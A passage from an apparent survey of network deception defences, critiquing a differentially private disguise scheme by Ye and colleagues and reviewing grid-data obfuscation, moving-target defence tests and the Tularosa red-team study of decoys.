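Adding or removing a record shifts this distribution by at most Δ. This changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δ / b) = e^ε, as the definition requires. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.3, the scale b is about 3.3 and the typical error is about 5, however many people are in the data.

Noise makes no sense when the output is a choice, such as which disguise to use. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism, from 2007, handles this case by giving each option r a score u(D, r) and picking it with probability proportional to

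exp(ε × u(D, r) / (2Δu)),

where Δu is the most that one record can change any score. Higher scores make an option more likely but never certain. If ε is 0.3 and Δu is 1, an option that scores 5 points more than another is about twice as likely.

Ye and colleagues treat the network as the dataset and each machine as a record. They want to protect the number of machines with each configuration. They use the Laplace mechanism to change these numbers and the exponential mechanism to pick what the machines display.

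### How the defender plays a round

At the start of each round, the defender adds Laplace noise, rounded up to a whole number, to the number of machines with each configuration. The result is the number of machines that will show that configuration. These numbers rarely add up to the true number of machines. If the total is too high, the defender adds honeypots to make up the difference, and if it is too low, the defender takes machines offline.

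Ye and colleagues illustrate this with three machines that each have a different configuration. The true counts are 1, 1 and 1, and the noisy counts might be 2, 1 and 1. The defender adds one honeypot and could then show machine 3 and the honeypot with the first configuration, machine 1 with the second and machine 2 with the third.

To assign the displays, the defender goes through the machines from the least valuable to the most valuable and draws a display for each. The probability of display c is proportional to

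exp((ε / n) × L(c) / (2 × u_max)),

where n is the number of machines and u_max is the worth of the most valuable one. L(c) is the loss the defender expects from attacks on c. It is the combined worth of the machines with configuration c, multiplied by the share of past rounds in which the attacker chose c. The defender updates these shares every ten rounds. If all the places for a display have gone, it draws again. Each disguise uses up part of a cost budget, and the defender skips any disguise it can no longer afford.

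The formula favours the displays with the highest expected losses so that machines of little value, which are assigned first, fill the places the attacker is likely to hit. Those places are then no longer free when the valuable machines are assigned.

The defender adds honeypots before the real machines and draws their displays in a similar way. When it has to take machines offline, it picks those whose expected loss from an attack most exceeds their loss from downtime.

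### What the numbers imply

In one of the main experiments, the network has 100 machines and 10 configurations, and ε is 0.3. Ye and colleagues divide ε equally among the ten counts, so the scale of the noise is 10 / 0.3, or about 33, while the counts themselves average 10. Half of all draws change a count by more than 23, and a tenth change it by more than 77. A count of 10 becomes negative about 36% of the time, and the published procedure has no rule for negative counts. The standard deviation of the total is about 149, so in nearly a quarter of rounds the defender would have to display fewer than zero machines.

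Most of this noise is unnecessary. A machine that joins or leaves the network changes only one of the ten counts, so the sensitivity of the whole list is still 1. Dwork and colleagues prove that noise of scale 1/ε on each count is enough, so the scale here would be 3.3 instead of 33. They also point out that earlier methods had added noise in proportion to the number of counts, as Ye and colleagues do.

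The assignment of displays has the opposite problem, because the draws hardly depend on the scores. The defender makes 100 draws, and each gets a hundredth of the privacy budget, or 0.003. Take the most extreme case, in which ten machines worth 20 each share a configuration that the attacker has chosen in every round so far. The expected loss for that display is 200, while for the others it is zero. The favoured display is then more likely than any other by a factor of

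exp(0.003 × 200 / (2 × 20)) = exp(0.015) ≈ 1.015.

The defender picks the favoured display with probability 10.14% and each of the others with probability 9.98%, so even here the choice is almost uniform. ε would have to be about 14 to make the favoured display twice as likely as another.

The defender's records of past attacks therefore have almost no effect on the disguise. The disguise depends instead on how many places each display has and the order in which the defender fills them. Suppose the noisy counts give 37 places to one display and 7 to each of the other nine, for a total of 100. The defender starts with the least valuable machines and spreads them evenly, so the small displays fill up first. By the time they are all full, the defender has placed about 75 machines. The other 25 or so, the most valuable in the network, must all go to the largest display.

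An attack in this game hits every machine behind the chosen display, not just one as in the Cyber Deception Game. With typical values, an attacker who chose the largest display in this example would gain about half the whole network's worth, five times as much as from a random display. The attacker could also tell that none of the machines were honeypots, because it knows the true number of machines and would see exactly that many.

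### The two attackers

Neither of the attackers that Ye and colleagues simulate uses this weakness. The first uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely it is that a machine showing configuration k′ really has configuration k:

q(k | k′) = q(k) × q(k′ | k) / q(k′).

The attacker knows q(k), the true share of machines with configuration k, and observes q(k′), the share that show k′ in the current round. It estimates q(k′ | k), the probability that a machine with configuration k shows k′, from its past attacks, which reveal the true configurations of the machines it hits. If it has attacked ten machines with configuration k and four of them showed k′, its estimate is 0.4. The attacker then estimates the value of a machine showing each configuration and usually attacks machines showing the one with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks a displayed configuration at random, so that the defender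 can't predict its choice.

This attacker knows the true counts, so the noise can't hide them. The real network also stays the same size throughout each game, except when the defender takes machines offline. The simulations therefore never test whether the method prevents the counting leak that motivated it.

The attacker also misuses Bayes' rule, because it combines an average over past rounds with the share of machines that have a given display in the current round. Suppose that in the past each configuration has appeared under each display a tenth of the time, and that the average machine is worth 10.5. If only 2 of 100 machines now have a certain display, the formula gives each of the ten possible true configurations a probability of 0.5, so the probabilities add up to 5 instead of 1. The attacker then estimates that each of those machines is worth 52.5, which is more than any machine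 in the network is worth. If 30 machines have the display, the estimate is 3.5 each.

The attacker therefore chooses the display with 2 machines and gains about 21. With no honeypots, it would have gained about 315 from the display with 30 machines. The attacker also estimates value per machine, although it gains from every machine it hits, so even correct probabilities wouldn't lead it to the larger display. These errors get worse when the counts change a lot from round to round, and only the differentially private defender is meant to cause such changes. Part of that defender's advantage over the others may come from the attacker's errors.

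The second attacker uses deep reinforcement learning. Its neural network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. It takes the attacker's choices in the last eight rounds and the gains from them, and outputs the configuration to attack next. This attacker can learn the defender's habits, such as always hiding valuable machines behind the same display. But it doesn't see how many machines are behind each display in the current round, so it can't find the largest group.

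Both attackers also keep records about configurations rather than individual machines. An attacker that broke into the office's database server on Monday and noted its address would still know what that machine was on Tuesday, whatever the scan showed. To prevent this, the defender would have to change the address as well, which is moving-target defence and not part of this model.

### What the simulations found

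Ye and colleagues compare their defender with two others, neither of which uses honeypots. The greedy defender follows a fixed rule based on the method of Schlenker and colleagues. The mixed greedy defender disguises valuable machines as less valuable ones with a certain probability.

A machine's worth is between 1 and 20. Disguising it costs a tenth of the displayed configuration's worth, a honeypot costs a fifth, and taking a machine offline loses 15% of its worth. Ye and colleagues chose these numbers to give what they consider the most representative results. They ran four series of experiments and averaged the results over 1,000 rounds.

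| What varies | Machines | Configurations | Cost budget per round | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | 50 to 250 | 5 to 25 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Number of configurations | 150 | 5 to 25 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Cost budget | 100 | 10 | 30 to 150 | 0.3 |
| Privacy budget | 150 | 15 | 1,000 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

In the first series, the Bayesian attacker gained about 30% less against the differentially private defender than against the greedy one, and about 12% less than against the mixed greedy one. The differentially private defender's costs were about 3% higher than the greedy defender's and about 5% higher than the mixed greedy defender's. In their closing summary, Ye and colleagues report larger differences for the experiments as a whole, with the attacker gaining 30 to 40% less and the defender's costs 5 to 8% higher.

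The deep-learning attacker did better than the Bayesian one against both greedy defenders, but only about as well against the differentially private one. Ye and colleagues conclude that differential privacy protects the defender however well the attacker reasons. A simpler explanation is that the defender draws new displays almost uniformly at random in every round, so the last eight rounds contain little to help an attacker predict the next, just as if the defender had picked every display by rolling a ten-sided die.

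The attacker's gain often stayed level for many rounds against the greedy defender, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that the attacker had worked out the defender's strategy. The gain kept fluctuating against their own defender, so they infer that the attacker couldn't predict that defender and that the game may have no equilibrium. But the number of honeypots and offline machines changes in every round, so the gain would fluctuate even if the attacker's strategy were perfect. Players can also be in equilibrium while their payoffs vary, as in the office's game of Linux and Windows, where the attacker gains 6, 3 or nothing on a given day.

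In the second series, the attacker gained less as the number of configurations increased, because the same 150 machines were spread over more displays and each attack hit fewer of them. The defender's costs rose because a random display is less likely to match the true configuration when there are more configurations. To explain this, Ye and colleagues describe a defender who disguises a machine with probability 1/2 if there are two configurations and 2/3 if there are three, which are the probabilities for a uniform choice.

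Raising the defender's budget from 60 to 150 per round cut the attacker's average gain from 88 to 57, or by 35%. Above about 90, the budget no longer restricted the defender much, which fits the prices, since disguising 100 machines at random costs about 95 per round. A small budget is especially harmful because the defender disguises the least valuable machines first. If it runs out of money, mostly valuable machines are left showing their true configurations. Ye and colleagues reply that the exponential mechanism gives every machine some chance of a disguise, but the random draw only decides what each machine displays, and the defender still treats the machines in a fixed order.

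In the last series, a smaller ε reduced the attacker's gain and raised the defender's costs. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the counts, which adds more honeypots in some rounds and takes more machines offline in others as its scale rises from 30 at ε = 0.5 to 150 at ε = 0.1. The assignment of displays can't explain the result, because each of the 150 draws gets at most 0.0033 of the privacy budget and is almost uniform at every setting. In these experiments, ε is in effect a setting for how many honeypots to add and how many machines to switch off.

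### Where the advantage comes from

Unlike the greedy defenders, the differentially private defender draws displays almost uniformly, adds honeypots and takes machines offline. Any of these could reduce the attacker's gain without differential privacy, and Ye and colleagues didn't test them separately. They also didn't compare it with a defender who picks displays uniformly at random and uses the same number of honeypots and offline machines. If that defender did equally well, the privacy mechanisms would have added nothing to the results. Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen (2026) use this kind of matched comparison to measure the benefit of deception, pairing each game with one that is the same except that the defender doesn't deceive.

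In an older experiment, Schlenker and colleagues found that random displays aren't always an improvement. They tested a version of their greedy method that draws displays at random, using a formula much like the exponential mechanism, on networks of 20 machines. When the draws were close to uniform, the defender did clearly worse than with the ordinary greedy method. When the draws strongly favoured good displays, the defender did slightly better, provided the method could try at least 8,000 orders of the machines. Being unpredictable doesn't help in that game because there is only one attack, by an attacker who knows the actual assignment. It helps a lot in the repeated game of Ye and colleagues, where a fixed rule designed for a single attack is a weak comparison. The mixed greedy defender is a fairer comparison, and the advantage over it was only 12%.

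Offline machines also make the differentially private defender look better than it is. Ye and colleagues report the attacker's gain and the defender's deployment costs, but their equations include the loss from downtime in neither. They include it only in the defender's total loss, which they don't report because they expect it to lead to the same conclusions. Switching off a machine therefore lowers the attacker's reported gain without raising the defender's reported costs.

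With the chosen values, the defender would often do better to leave a machine on than to take it offline. If the attacker picks each of ten displays equally often, a machine left on loses a tenth of its worth per round on average, while taking it offline loses 15%. Ye and colleagues require only that a machine's worth exceed the loss from downtime, which does not account for the chance that nobody attacks it in that round.

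The reported costs are also hard to reconcile with the published noise formula. With 100 machines, 10 configurations and ε = 0.3, the defender would add an average of about 60 honeypots per round, at a cost of about 2.1 each. Even allowing for savings in rounds with fewer machines to disguise, its costs should be well over 50% higher than those of a defender who disguises every machine and adds no honeypots. Ye and colleagues report a difference of 3 to 5%. Their simulations may have used less noise than the formula gives or limited the number of honeypots, either of which would change how the results relate to ε.

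*A Differential Privacy Mechanism for Deceiving Cyber Attacks in IoT Networks* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2022) uses differential privacy to hide how many devices are in each part of a network of connected appliances and sensors, because these numbers can reveal what each part is for. Differential privacy suits this problem better because it adds noise to the totals, which are what the defender wants to hide. The defender combines the noise with decoys and address changes, and can deploy these at random or by a more selective rule. In the experiments, the selective rule was more cost-effective under the same settings.

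## What does the privacy guarantee promise, and for how many rounds?

Differential privacy limits how much each output can change an attacker's beliefs, and the limit loosens as outputs accumulate. Ye and colleagues conclude from their proofs that the attacker can't deduce the machines' exact configurations, which is more than differential privacy guarantees.

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, express this limit as a formula. If an attacker believes with probability p that a certain machine is in the network, then after one output of an ε-differentially private procedure that probability is at most

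p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε)).

With ε = 0.3, an attacker's 10% suspicion can rise to at most 13%. Cleverer reasoning doesn't help the attacker, because this limit already allows for perfect use of Bayes' rule. But if the defender draws fresh noise in every round, the values of ε add up.

| Rounds at ε = 0.3 | Total ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 33% |
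| 10 | 3 | 69% |
| 20 | 6 | 98% |

A similar formula limits how far a belief can fall. An attacker who is rightly 90% sure of something will still be at least 87% sure after one round. Differential privacy therefore makes an output uninformative, but it can't mislead an attacker who understands the procedure. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that someone deciding whether to publish data should look at the change in belief, because that is what the publication adds. A network defender also has to consider the final belief, because a machine that the attacker has identified with 87% confidence is in danger wherever that confidence came from.

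The attacker in Kazan and colleagues' formula knows every record except the one in question. An attacker who knows less can learn more from a single output. Suppose the office bought ten identical desktops, and the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that they run Linux. The defender publishes the number of Linux machines with the standard noise for ε = 0.3. The two possible counts differ by ten, so one output can raise the attacker's belief that a particular desktop runs Linux from 10% to 69%.

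*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) states the guarantee in a form that still holds here. It compares what the attacker believes after seeing the output with what the attacker would have believed if the procedure had left out one record. Leaving out one desktop would hardly have changed that belief, because the other nine reveal the answer.

The guarantee also concerns whether a machine is present, and it is weaker for the machine's configuration. Changing a machine from Linux to Windows amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the general limit for a configuration is 2ε. Under that limit, a 10% suspicion can rise to as much as 17% in one round.

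### Adding up the budget within a round

The defender uses the real network twice in each round, first to produce the noisy counts and then to assign the displays. Ye and colleagues argue that each step is ε-differentially private and that the whole round is too. For the second claim they rely on parallel composition, a rule for calculations that use separate parts of the data. Because each record enters only one calculation, the privacy budgets are not summed. Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck (2019) state the rule for disjoint subsets in *Differential Privacy for Power Grid Obfuscation*.

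Ye and colleagues apply it because their assignment step has three versions, for a noisy total equal to, above or below the true one, and only one runs in any round. This is a good reason not to add up the budgets of all three. But the version that runs uses the same machines as the counting step before it, so those two budgets do add up, to 0.6 per round instead of 0.3.

Parallel composition does apply to the counts, because each machine has only one configuration and the ten counts therefore cover separate groups. Ye and colleagues don't use it there. They add up ten budgets instead, which explains the tenfold excess of noise described in the previous section. The extra noise partly rescues their claim, because the counts use only 0.03 of the budget per round and the two steps together would come to 0.33.

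When there are honeypots, the assignment step exceeds the budget of 0.3 assumed in that calculation, because Ye and colleagues raise the budget in proportion to the number of machines displayed. Displaying 160 machines instead of 100 raises it by 60%.

A bigger problem is that the proof covers only the random draws. The defender also sorts the machines by their real worth and fills a limited number of places in that order. In the previous section's example, one display has 37 places and nine others have 7 each. If a machine is the least valuable, the defender places it first, and it gets one of the small displays about 90% of the time. If it is the most valuable, the defender places it last, when the small displays are almost certainly full, and the chance falls below 1 in 100,000. Even with the limit of 2ε for a change of configuration, these two probabilities should differ by a factor of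 at most 1.8. An attacker who sees a machine with one of the small displays can practically rule out that it is the most valuable one.

The defender uses no randomness in choosing which machines to take offline. It scores each machine by its expected loss from an attack minus its loss from downtime. At the start of the main experiments with ten configurations, this score is 10% − 15% = −5% of a machine's worth, so the least valuable machine has the highest score and goes offline first. If ten machines disappear from a scan, an attacker who knows the rule can conclude that they probably have the least valuable configuration. The scores later change with the record of attacks, which the attacker also knows.

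The defender could repair this step by adding noise to the scores, as Wu and Dvorkin (2025) do in *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees*. Their program has to pick the power grid limits that an attack would strain most, and the list would reveal something about the real demand for electricity. They add noise to each score before taking the highest, and they count every pick against the privacy budget. But in the deception game, the defender often has to remove dozens of machines, so each pick would get a tiny share of ε and would be almost random.

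### Information without noise

The attacker in this game already knows the true counts. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits only what an output adds to existing knowledge.

The payoffs from attacks are a more serious problem because they reveal each machine's real type. A privacy proof for the whole game would have to count them as outputs. A payoff of 20 is certain if the machine is worth 20 and impossible if it is worth 4, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

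The privacy guarantee could reasonably be limited to machines the attacker hasn't entered, since a disguise has already failed once the attacker is inside. This limit makes the guarantee much narrower, and it assumes that the attacker can't recognise the same machine in a later round.

### Why the bound on rounds is too high

Ye and colleagues recognise that privacy weakens over many rounds, and they offer a bound. If each round uses ε and the total should stay within ε′, they allow

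ε′ (e^ε′ − 1) / (ε (e^ε − 1))

rounds. For a total of 3 at 0.3 per round, this gives about 545. Simple addition gives 10.

The proof compares what an attacker might see in two networks that differ by one machine. The logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probabilities in the two networks measures how much that observation reveals. Differential privacy limits this logarithm to at most ε, so its average is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is about 0.105 for ε = 0.3. The averages of successive rounds add up, so after 545 rounds the total is at most about 57. The same formula gives about 57 for a single output with ε = 3, and Ye and colleagues conclude that 545 rounds are as private as one such output.

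This reverses the result they rely on. A small worst case guarantees a small average, but the converse doesn't hold. An average of 57 is also inconsistent with a worst case of 3, because an average can't be higher than the worst case.

The survey technique from the previous section is a counterexample. Suppose the defender announces in each round whether a certain machine runs Linux, and tells the truth 57% of the time. Each announcement satisfies the definition with ε = 0.3. After 545 rounds, an attacker who goes with the more frequent answer will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

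Simple addition can be too strict because it assumes that every round reveals as much as possible. Researchers often allow for this by adding a second number, δ, to the right-hand side of the definition, which permits a small excess. Kazan and colleagues give the formula for the best possible accounting of this kind. With δ at about 0.0006, a total of 3 covers 12 rounds, and with δ at about 0.017 it covers 20, which is twice the ten rounds that simple addition allows but still far fewer than 545.

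The defender could also draw the noise once and reuse the result, which would consume no more of the privacy budget. But the disguise would then be fixed, and an attacker could learn it by breaking into machines, so the defender does better in the game by redrawing often, even though each new draw uses more of the budget.

If the noise is drawn afresh each round, an attacker who sees the noisy counts can average them. In the setting with 100 machines and ten configurations, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 47. After 1,000 rounds, the length of the main experiments, the average is off by only about 1.5 machines. At an ε of 0.3 per round, the total over those rounds is 300, which allows almost any change in the attacker's beliefs.

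### What happened in longer games

Ye and colleagues also ran longer games with ε = 0.3. The attacker's gain rose gradually with the number of rounds, especially after about 2,000, while the defender's costs stayed the same. The main experiments stopped at 1,000 rounds, so their averages don't include most of this rise.

Ye and colleagues see the rise as confirmation of their bound. But the bound gives a number of rounds only for a chosen total ε, and they don't name one for this experiment. A total of 3 gives 545 rounds and a total of 4 gives about 2,040, so almost any turning point would fit some choice of ε. The guarantee also weakens from the first round, with no threshold at which it suddenly fails. They also didn't run the longer games with the greedy defenders, so we can't tell whether the privacy noise delayed the attacker's progress.

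Their suggestion that the game may have no equilibrium also conflicts with their analysis, which describes each round as a finite table of payoffs with a minimax solution. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has such a solution, and John Nash later proved that finite games in general have an equilibrium. The best argument for their view is that the attacker doesn't know which assignments the random counts allow the defender to use, which makes the equilibrium hard for the attacker to compute. Play may therefore never settle down, even if an equilibrium exists.

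### Hiding totals instead of machines

Yang and colleagues study networks of connected appliances and sensors, where differential privacy is a more natural choice because the secrets are totals. They want to hide the number of virtual segments in the network and the number of devices in each. They prove that their method satisfies differential privacy and use a greedy algorithm to explore the trade-off between protection and the defender's costs.

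If each device belongs to one segment, parallel composition applies and the counts need little noise. But noise that hides one device may not hide what a segment is for. At ε = 0.3, the typical error is about five devices, so an attacker could easily tell a segment with 3 cameras from one with 40 sensors. Making those segments as hard to tell apart as two that differ by one device would take 37 times as much noise, and many more decoys. Repeated scans would also use up the privacy budget if the defender added fresh noise each time.

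### Publishing data about power grids

A power grid operator may need to disguise its data only once, which avoids most of the difficulty of protecting data over many rounds. Researchers need realistic grid data, but an attacker could use the same data to choose targets. Fioretto and colleagues add noise to the electrical properties of each power line. Noise alone often produces a grid that couldn't operate, so they then adjust the noisy values until the published grid works and has realistic running costs. Such adjustments use no further privacy budget as long as they rely only on noisy or public data.

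The method was tested against an attacker who disables the lines that carry the most power according to the published data. On a standard test grid with 39 nodes, when an attacker had the real data and disabled 5% of the lines, the operator could restore almost none of the demand. With enough noise in the published data, an attacker who had only that data did about as much damage as one who picked lines at random.

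A second version had to keep the running costs realistic at several levels of demand. Fioretto and colleagues still drew the same noise only once, so the formal guarantee didn't change. But with seven or more levels, up to 90% of the lines the attacker chose using the published data were ones it would have chosen using the real data. The extra requirements left so little freedom that the published grid had to resemble the real one. ε is therefore a poor measure of how well the published data protects the grid from this attack.

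In *Privacy-Preserving Obfuscation of Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Fioretto, Mak and Van Hentenryck, 2019), the same researchers also hide the locations of generators by shuffling them with the exponential mechanism. With enough shuffling, an attacker who can disable one of n generators hits the most heavily used one with probability close to 1/n. The method doesn't minimise the damage directly, because calculating it requires the real network, and using that network again would reveal more about it.

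Wu and Dvorkin's method takes the attack into account. Their attacker falsifies electricity demand readings, keeping the total unchanged, to make the grid more expensive to run. They first tested ordinary privacy-protected data with ε = 1. In three of four test grids, attacks that changed readings by up to 5% raised costs by about the same percentage as with the real data. In the largest grid, they raised costs by 1.8%, compared with 6.5% with the real data.

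Wu and Dvorkin's method starts from the noisy data and searches for a version in which attacks don't raise the costs. The search uses only noisy estimates of the real demand and costs, so it uses no extra privacy budget. In the smallest grid, the method removed the attacker's gain entirely and kept the normal running costs realistic. However, they appear to calculate the damage on the published demand rather than the real demand. If so, the published data makes attacks look pointless, but the real grid may be as vulnerable as before, and an attacker who knows how they produced the data has little reason to be discouraged.

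These methods also protect different things, though all of them use differential privacy. *Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* (2026) points out that recent methods for generating realistic power-flow data don't guarantee the privacy of the grid's layout. Its own guarantee covers the parameters of the model that generates the data.

### Noise compared with optimised disguises

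The noise in a differentially private disguise depends on ε, whereas an optimised disguise depends on what each machine is worth to the attacker. The office's three machines from the Cyber Deception Game are worth 10, 4 and 1. If each machine shows its true label 40% of the time and each of the other two labels 30% of the time, the disguise satisfies the definition for each machine's configuration with ε = 0.3. An attacker who knows these probabilities and picks the most promising machine gains about 5.5 on average. Making all three machines look alike limits the average gain to 5 and needs no randomness. At ε = 3, the machines show their true labels 91% of the time and the attacker gains about 9.3, nearly as much as the 10 it would gain if they always showed them.

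The optimised disguise does better here because the defender can make the machines identical. When that is impossible, the best disguise depends on the machines' worth, which the defender may misjudge. Noise set only by ε doesn't depend on estimates of that worth.

In *Privacy Games*, Shokri (2014) compared differential privacy with a Stackelberg game as ways to hide people's locations from a phone service. He divided an area around Lausanne into 300 cells and used the real movements of ten people. Differential privacy limited the attacker's information, while the game kept the attacker's average error, in kilometres, above a chosen minimum. Each method used as few false locations as its privacy requirement allowed.

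For equal protection against an attacker with the expected knowledge, the optimised method needed far fewer false reports than differential privacy. But differential privacy held up better when the attacker knew more than expected, such as where the person lived and worked. A defender who is unsure what the attacker already knows may therefore have good reason to choose differential privacy despite the extra false reports.

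Shokri also combined the two requirements in one optimisation problem. The combined method gave as much protection as whichever separate method protected better, and it reduced the data's usefulness no more than whichever reduced it more. A network defender could similarly choose the least harmful disguise that satisfies a privacy limit. However, Shokri's model covers a single report and assumes that someone has already adjusted ε and the attacker's knowledge for earlier ones. In a repeated deception game, the defender would have to make those adjustments after every scan and break-in.

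## Do these defences hold up on emulated networks and against human and AI attackers?

Almost every result so far comes from a simulator, in which an attack succeeds with a probability that the researchers chose. An emulated network is more realistic. Its machines and cables are virtual, but they run real server software and carry real traffic, so whether an exploit works depends on the software it targets.

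### Changing paths on an emulated network

Farhad and colleagues' test network, MTD-Playground, has four switches and five hosts in nearly the same layout as the office's network. The defence changes only the path that traffic takes between the machines. The controller picks an available path at random every 10, 20 or 30 seconds.

The attacker tries to reach the database in three ways. In the first, it exploits a software flaw to run its own code on the web server, then moves on to the application server. In the second, it tricks the web server into forwarding requests to the application server, which saves a round of scanning. In the third, it starts with a stolen login. The attacker knows that the network changes, but not its layout, its current paths or the schedule of changes.

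| | No defence | Every 30 s | Every 20 s | Every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, code execution | 100% | 54% | 36% | 4% |
| Success, forwarded requests | 100% | 73% | 60% | 20% |
| Success, stolen login | 100% | 64% | 49% | 16% |
| Time needed, code execution | 63 s | 90 s | 109 s | 311 s |
| Time needed, forwarded requests | 43 s | 63 s | 75 s | 210 s |
| Time needed, stolen login | 63 s | 84 s | 95 s | 160 s |

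These numbers look like counts of real attacks, but they come from formulas. Farhad and colleagues did run the attacks on the network. For the success rates, however, they assumed that the attacker needs 3 seconds to scan and 5 to use an exploit. If the paths change every T seconds, they put the chance that a scan is still valid when the attacker strikes at

(T − 8) / T.

For T = 10, each scan has a 20% chance of being valid. The first attack needs two valid scans, so its success rate is 0.2², or 4%. The second needs only one, so its success rate is 20%. The 100% success rate without a defence is also an assumption, because the formula treats every scan of an unchanging network as valid.

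The results depend heavily on the attacker's assumed speed. If the attacker needs 5 seconds in total instead of 8, its success at the shortest interval rises from 4% to 25% in the first attack and from 20% to 50% in the second. The assumed 3 seconds are also much shorter than most scans on the test network, which took 15 to 21 seconds. With 20 seconds in the formula, no attack would succeed at an interval of 10 or 20 seconds.

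A more basic problem is that the formula treats a scan as useless once the path has changed, even though the new path leads to the same server with the same flaw. Changing an address or an operating system can make an exploit miss its target, but it isn't clear why changing the route would.

The fixed schedule is another weakness. The formula gives the chance that an eight-second job started at a random moment finishes before the next change. An attacker who could tell when a change had just happened would have ten seconds to do the job and would always finish in time. Regular presses in FlipIt fail against a well-informed attacker for the same reason. No part of this defence adapts to the attacker, so the test can't show how well a learned policy would work on a real network.

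The times in the table are for an attacker that keeps trying until it succeeds, while the success rates are for one that gets a single try at each stage. An attacker with a 4% success rate would therefore still reach the data after about five minutes if it kept trying. That delay helps only if the defender notices the attack and responds in the meantime.

Some results seem to come from measurements. Copying the stolen data took 2.5 seconds without the defence and 13 to 15 seconds when paths changed every 10 seconds. But in all three attacks, the figure for 10-second changes is 1.81 times the figure for 30-second changes, and the scan times show similarly constant ratios. Farhad and colleagues may have scaled some of these values instead of measuring each one.

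The performance overhead was moderate. At the shortest interval, a request to the web server took 9.1 milliseconds instead of 5.2, and the controller's processor load rose from 7.6% to 14.9%. None of the ten test runs interrupted service, whereas an earlier system that rebuilt virtual machines did so for about 11 seconds each time. The network carried up to 31% more traffic, but Farhad and colleagues attribute this to more direct forwarding rules, which a network with fixed paths could also use. They report an overall overhead of 4.9% for every interval, but calculated it from measurements at the 30-second interval. The same formula gives about 23% with the 10-second measurements.

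Farhad and colleagues also reviewed 15 earlier studies of moving-target defence and found differences and gaps that prevent anyone from ranking these defences by published results. The studies used four different controllers and networks ranging from three machines to several internet providers. Most tested a single type of attack, such as scanning or flooding, and only two followed an attack through several stages. Nine measured how accurate the attacker's reconnaissance was but defined accuracy differently. All 15 discussed the load on the controller, but none measured its processor or memory use.

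Even on the same network, the result depends on which attacker the researchers choose. In *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation*, Reti, Elzer and colleagues (2023) ran three scripted attackers against honeypots and changing addresses. When addresses changed every 25 steps, an attacker that scanned the whole network before striking never won, because its information was out of date by then. One that scanned a single machine and attacked it immediately did best. With both defences in use, it won 44% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the first attacker and 30% for one that skipped detailed scans.

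### Avoiding repetition in a power grid

Moves can also be predictable because the defender responds to similar conditions in the same way. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) studies this problem in power grids. The attacker falsifies sensor readings to mislead the grid's operator. The operator checks whether the readings fit a mathematical model of the grid, so an attacker who knows the model can invent readings that pass. The defender uses devices on some power lines to change their electrical properties, so that readings invented with the old model no longer fit.

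Earlier methods compute one best set of adjustments for each situation. Electricity demand is often much the same from day to day, so the adjustments are too, and an attacker who records enough readings can learn the altered model. Xiao and Weng trained a generative model, a neural network that can produce many different solutions to the same problem, to propose five sets of adjustments at a time. The defender uses either the best-scoring set or one picked at random.

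The test used a simulated grid with 118 nodes, where demand varied by about 2%. The attacker trained a neural network on past readings and used it to produce 100 attacks, each a set of false readings. The operator detected fewer of these attacks as the attacker got more past readings to train on. Detection fell fastest when the defender computed a single best set, more slowly when it took the best of the five, and most slowly when it picked at random.

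The gap between the last two is good evidence that variety itself helps, because the defender chose from the same five sets in both cases. The same pattern appeared with a second generative model that produced worse adjustments. Variety didn't require weaker protection here. With the new method's adjustments, the operator detected an average of 98.5% of attacks based on the old model, compared with 95.7% for the method that computes a single best set. The new method also added less to generating costs, about $1,700 an hour instead of $5,300.

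Random choice slowed the attacker's learning but did not stop it. The defender also chose among all usable sets with equal probability, whereas the equilibrium in the office's game of Linux and Windows favours one system. Xiao and Weng leave the study of an attacker that learns to recognise the recurring sets to later work.

### Professional human attackers

The best evidence about human attackers comes from the Tularosa study, in which more than 130 professional red-teamers attacked a simulated company network. Red-teamers are security specialists organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) reports that each participant received a separate copy of a network with 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as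 real machines would but rejected every attempt to log in or break in.

The researchers independently varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that there might be deception on it, which made four groups. The study lasted two days, and the researchers changed some of the conditions on the second day to see whether any effects persisted.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed a day's work by 123 of the participants. One measure was their use of EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit. The researchers had deliberately left several real machines vulnerable to it.

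| Group | People | Successful exploits reported, average | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Telling people about deception had no statistically significant effect when there were no decoys. They reported fewer successes on average, but individual results varied so much that this could be chance. Some blamed deception for their difficulties, and one wrote that the network "was filled with deception" when it contained none. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that an attacker might mistake for a trick.

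Decoys slowed the attackers. Participants who faced them reported fewer successful exploits and directed commands at fewer real machines, about 23 on average instead of 32. Of their commands that named a machine's address, 52% named a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so the participants seem to have done no better than chance at avoiding them. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

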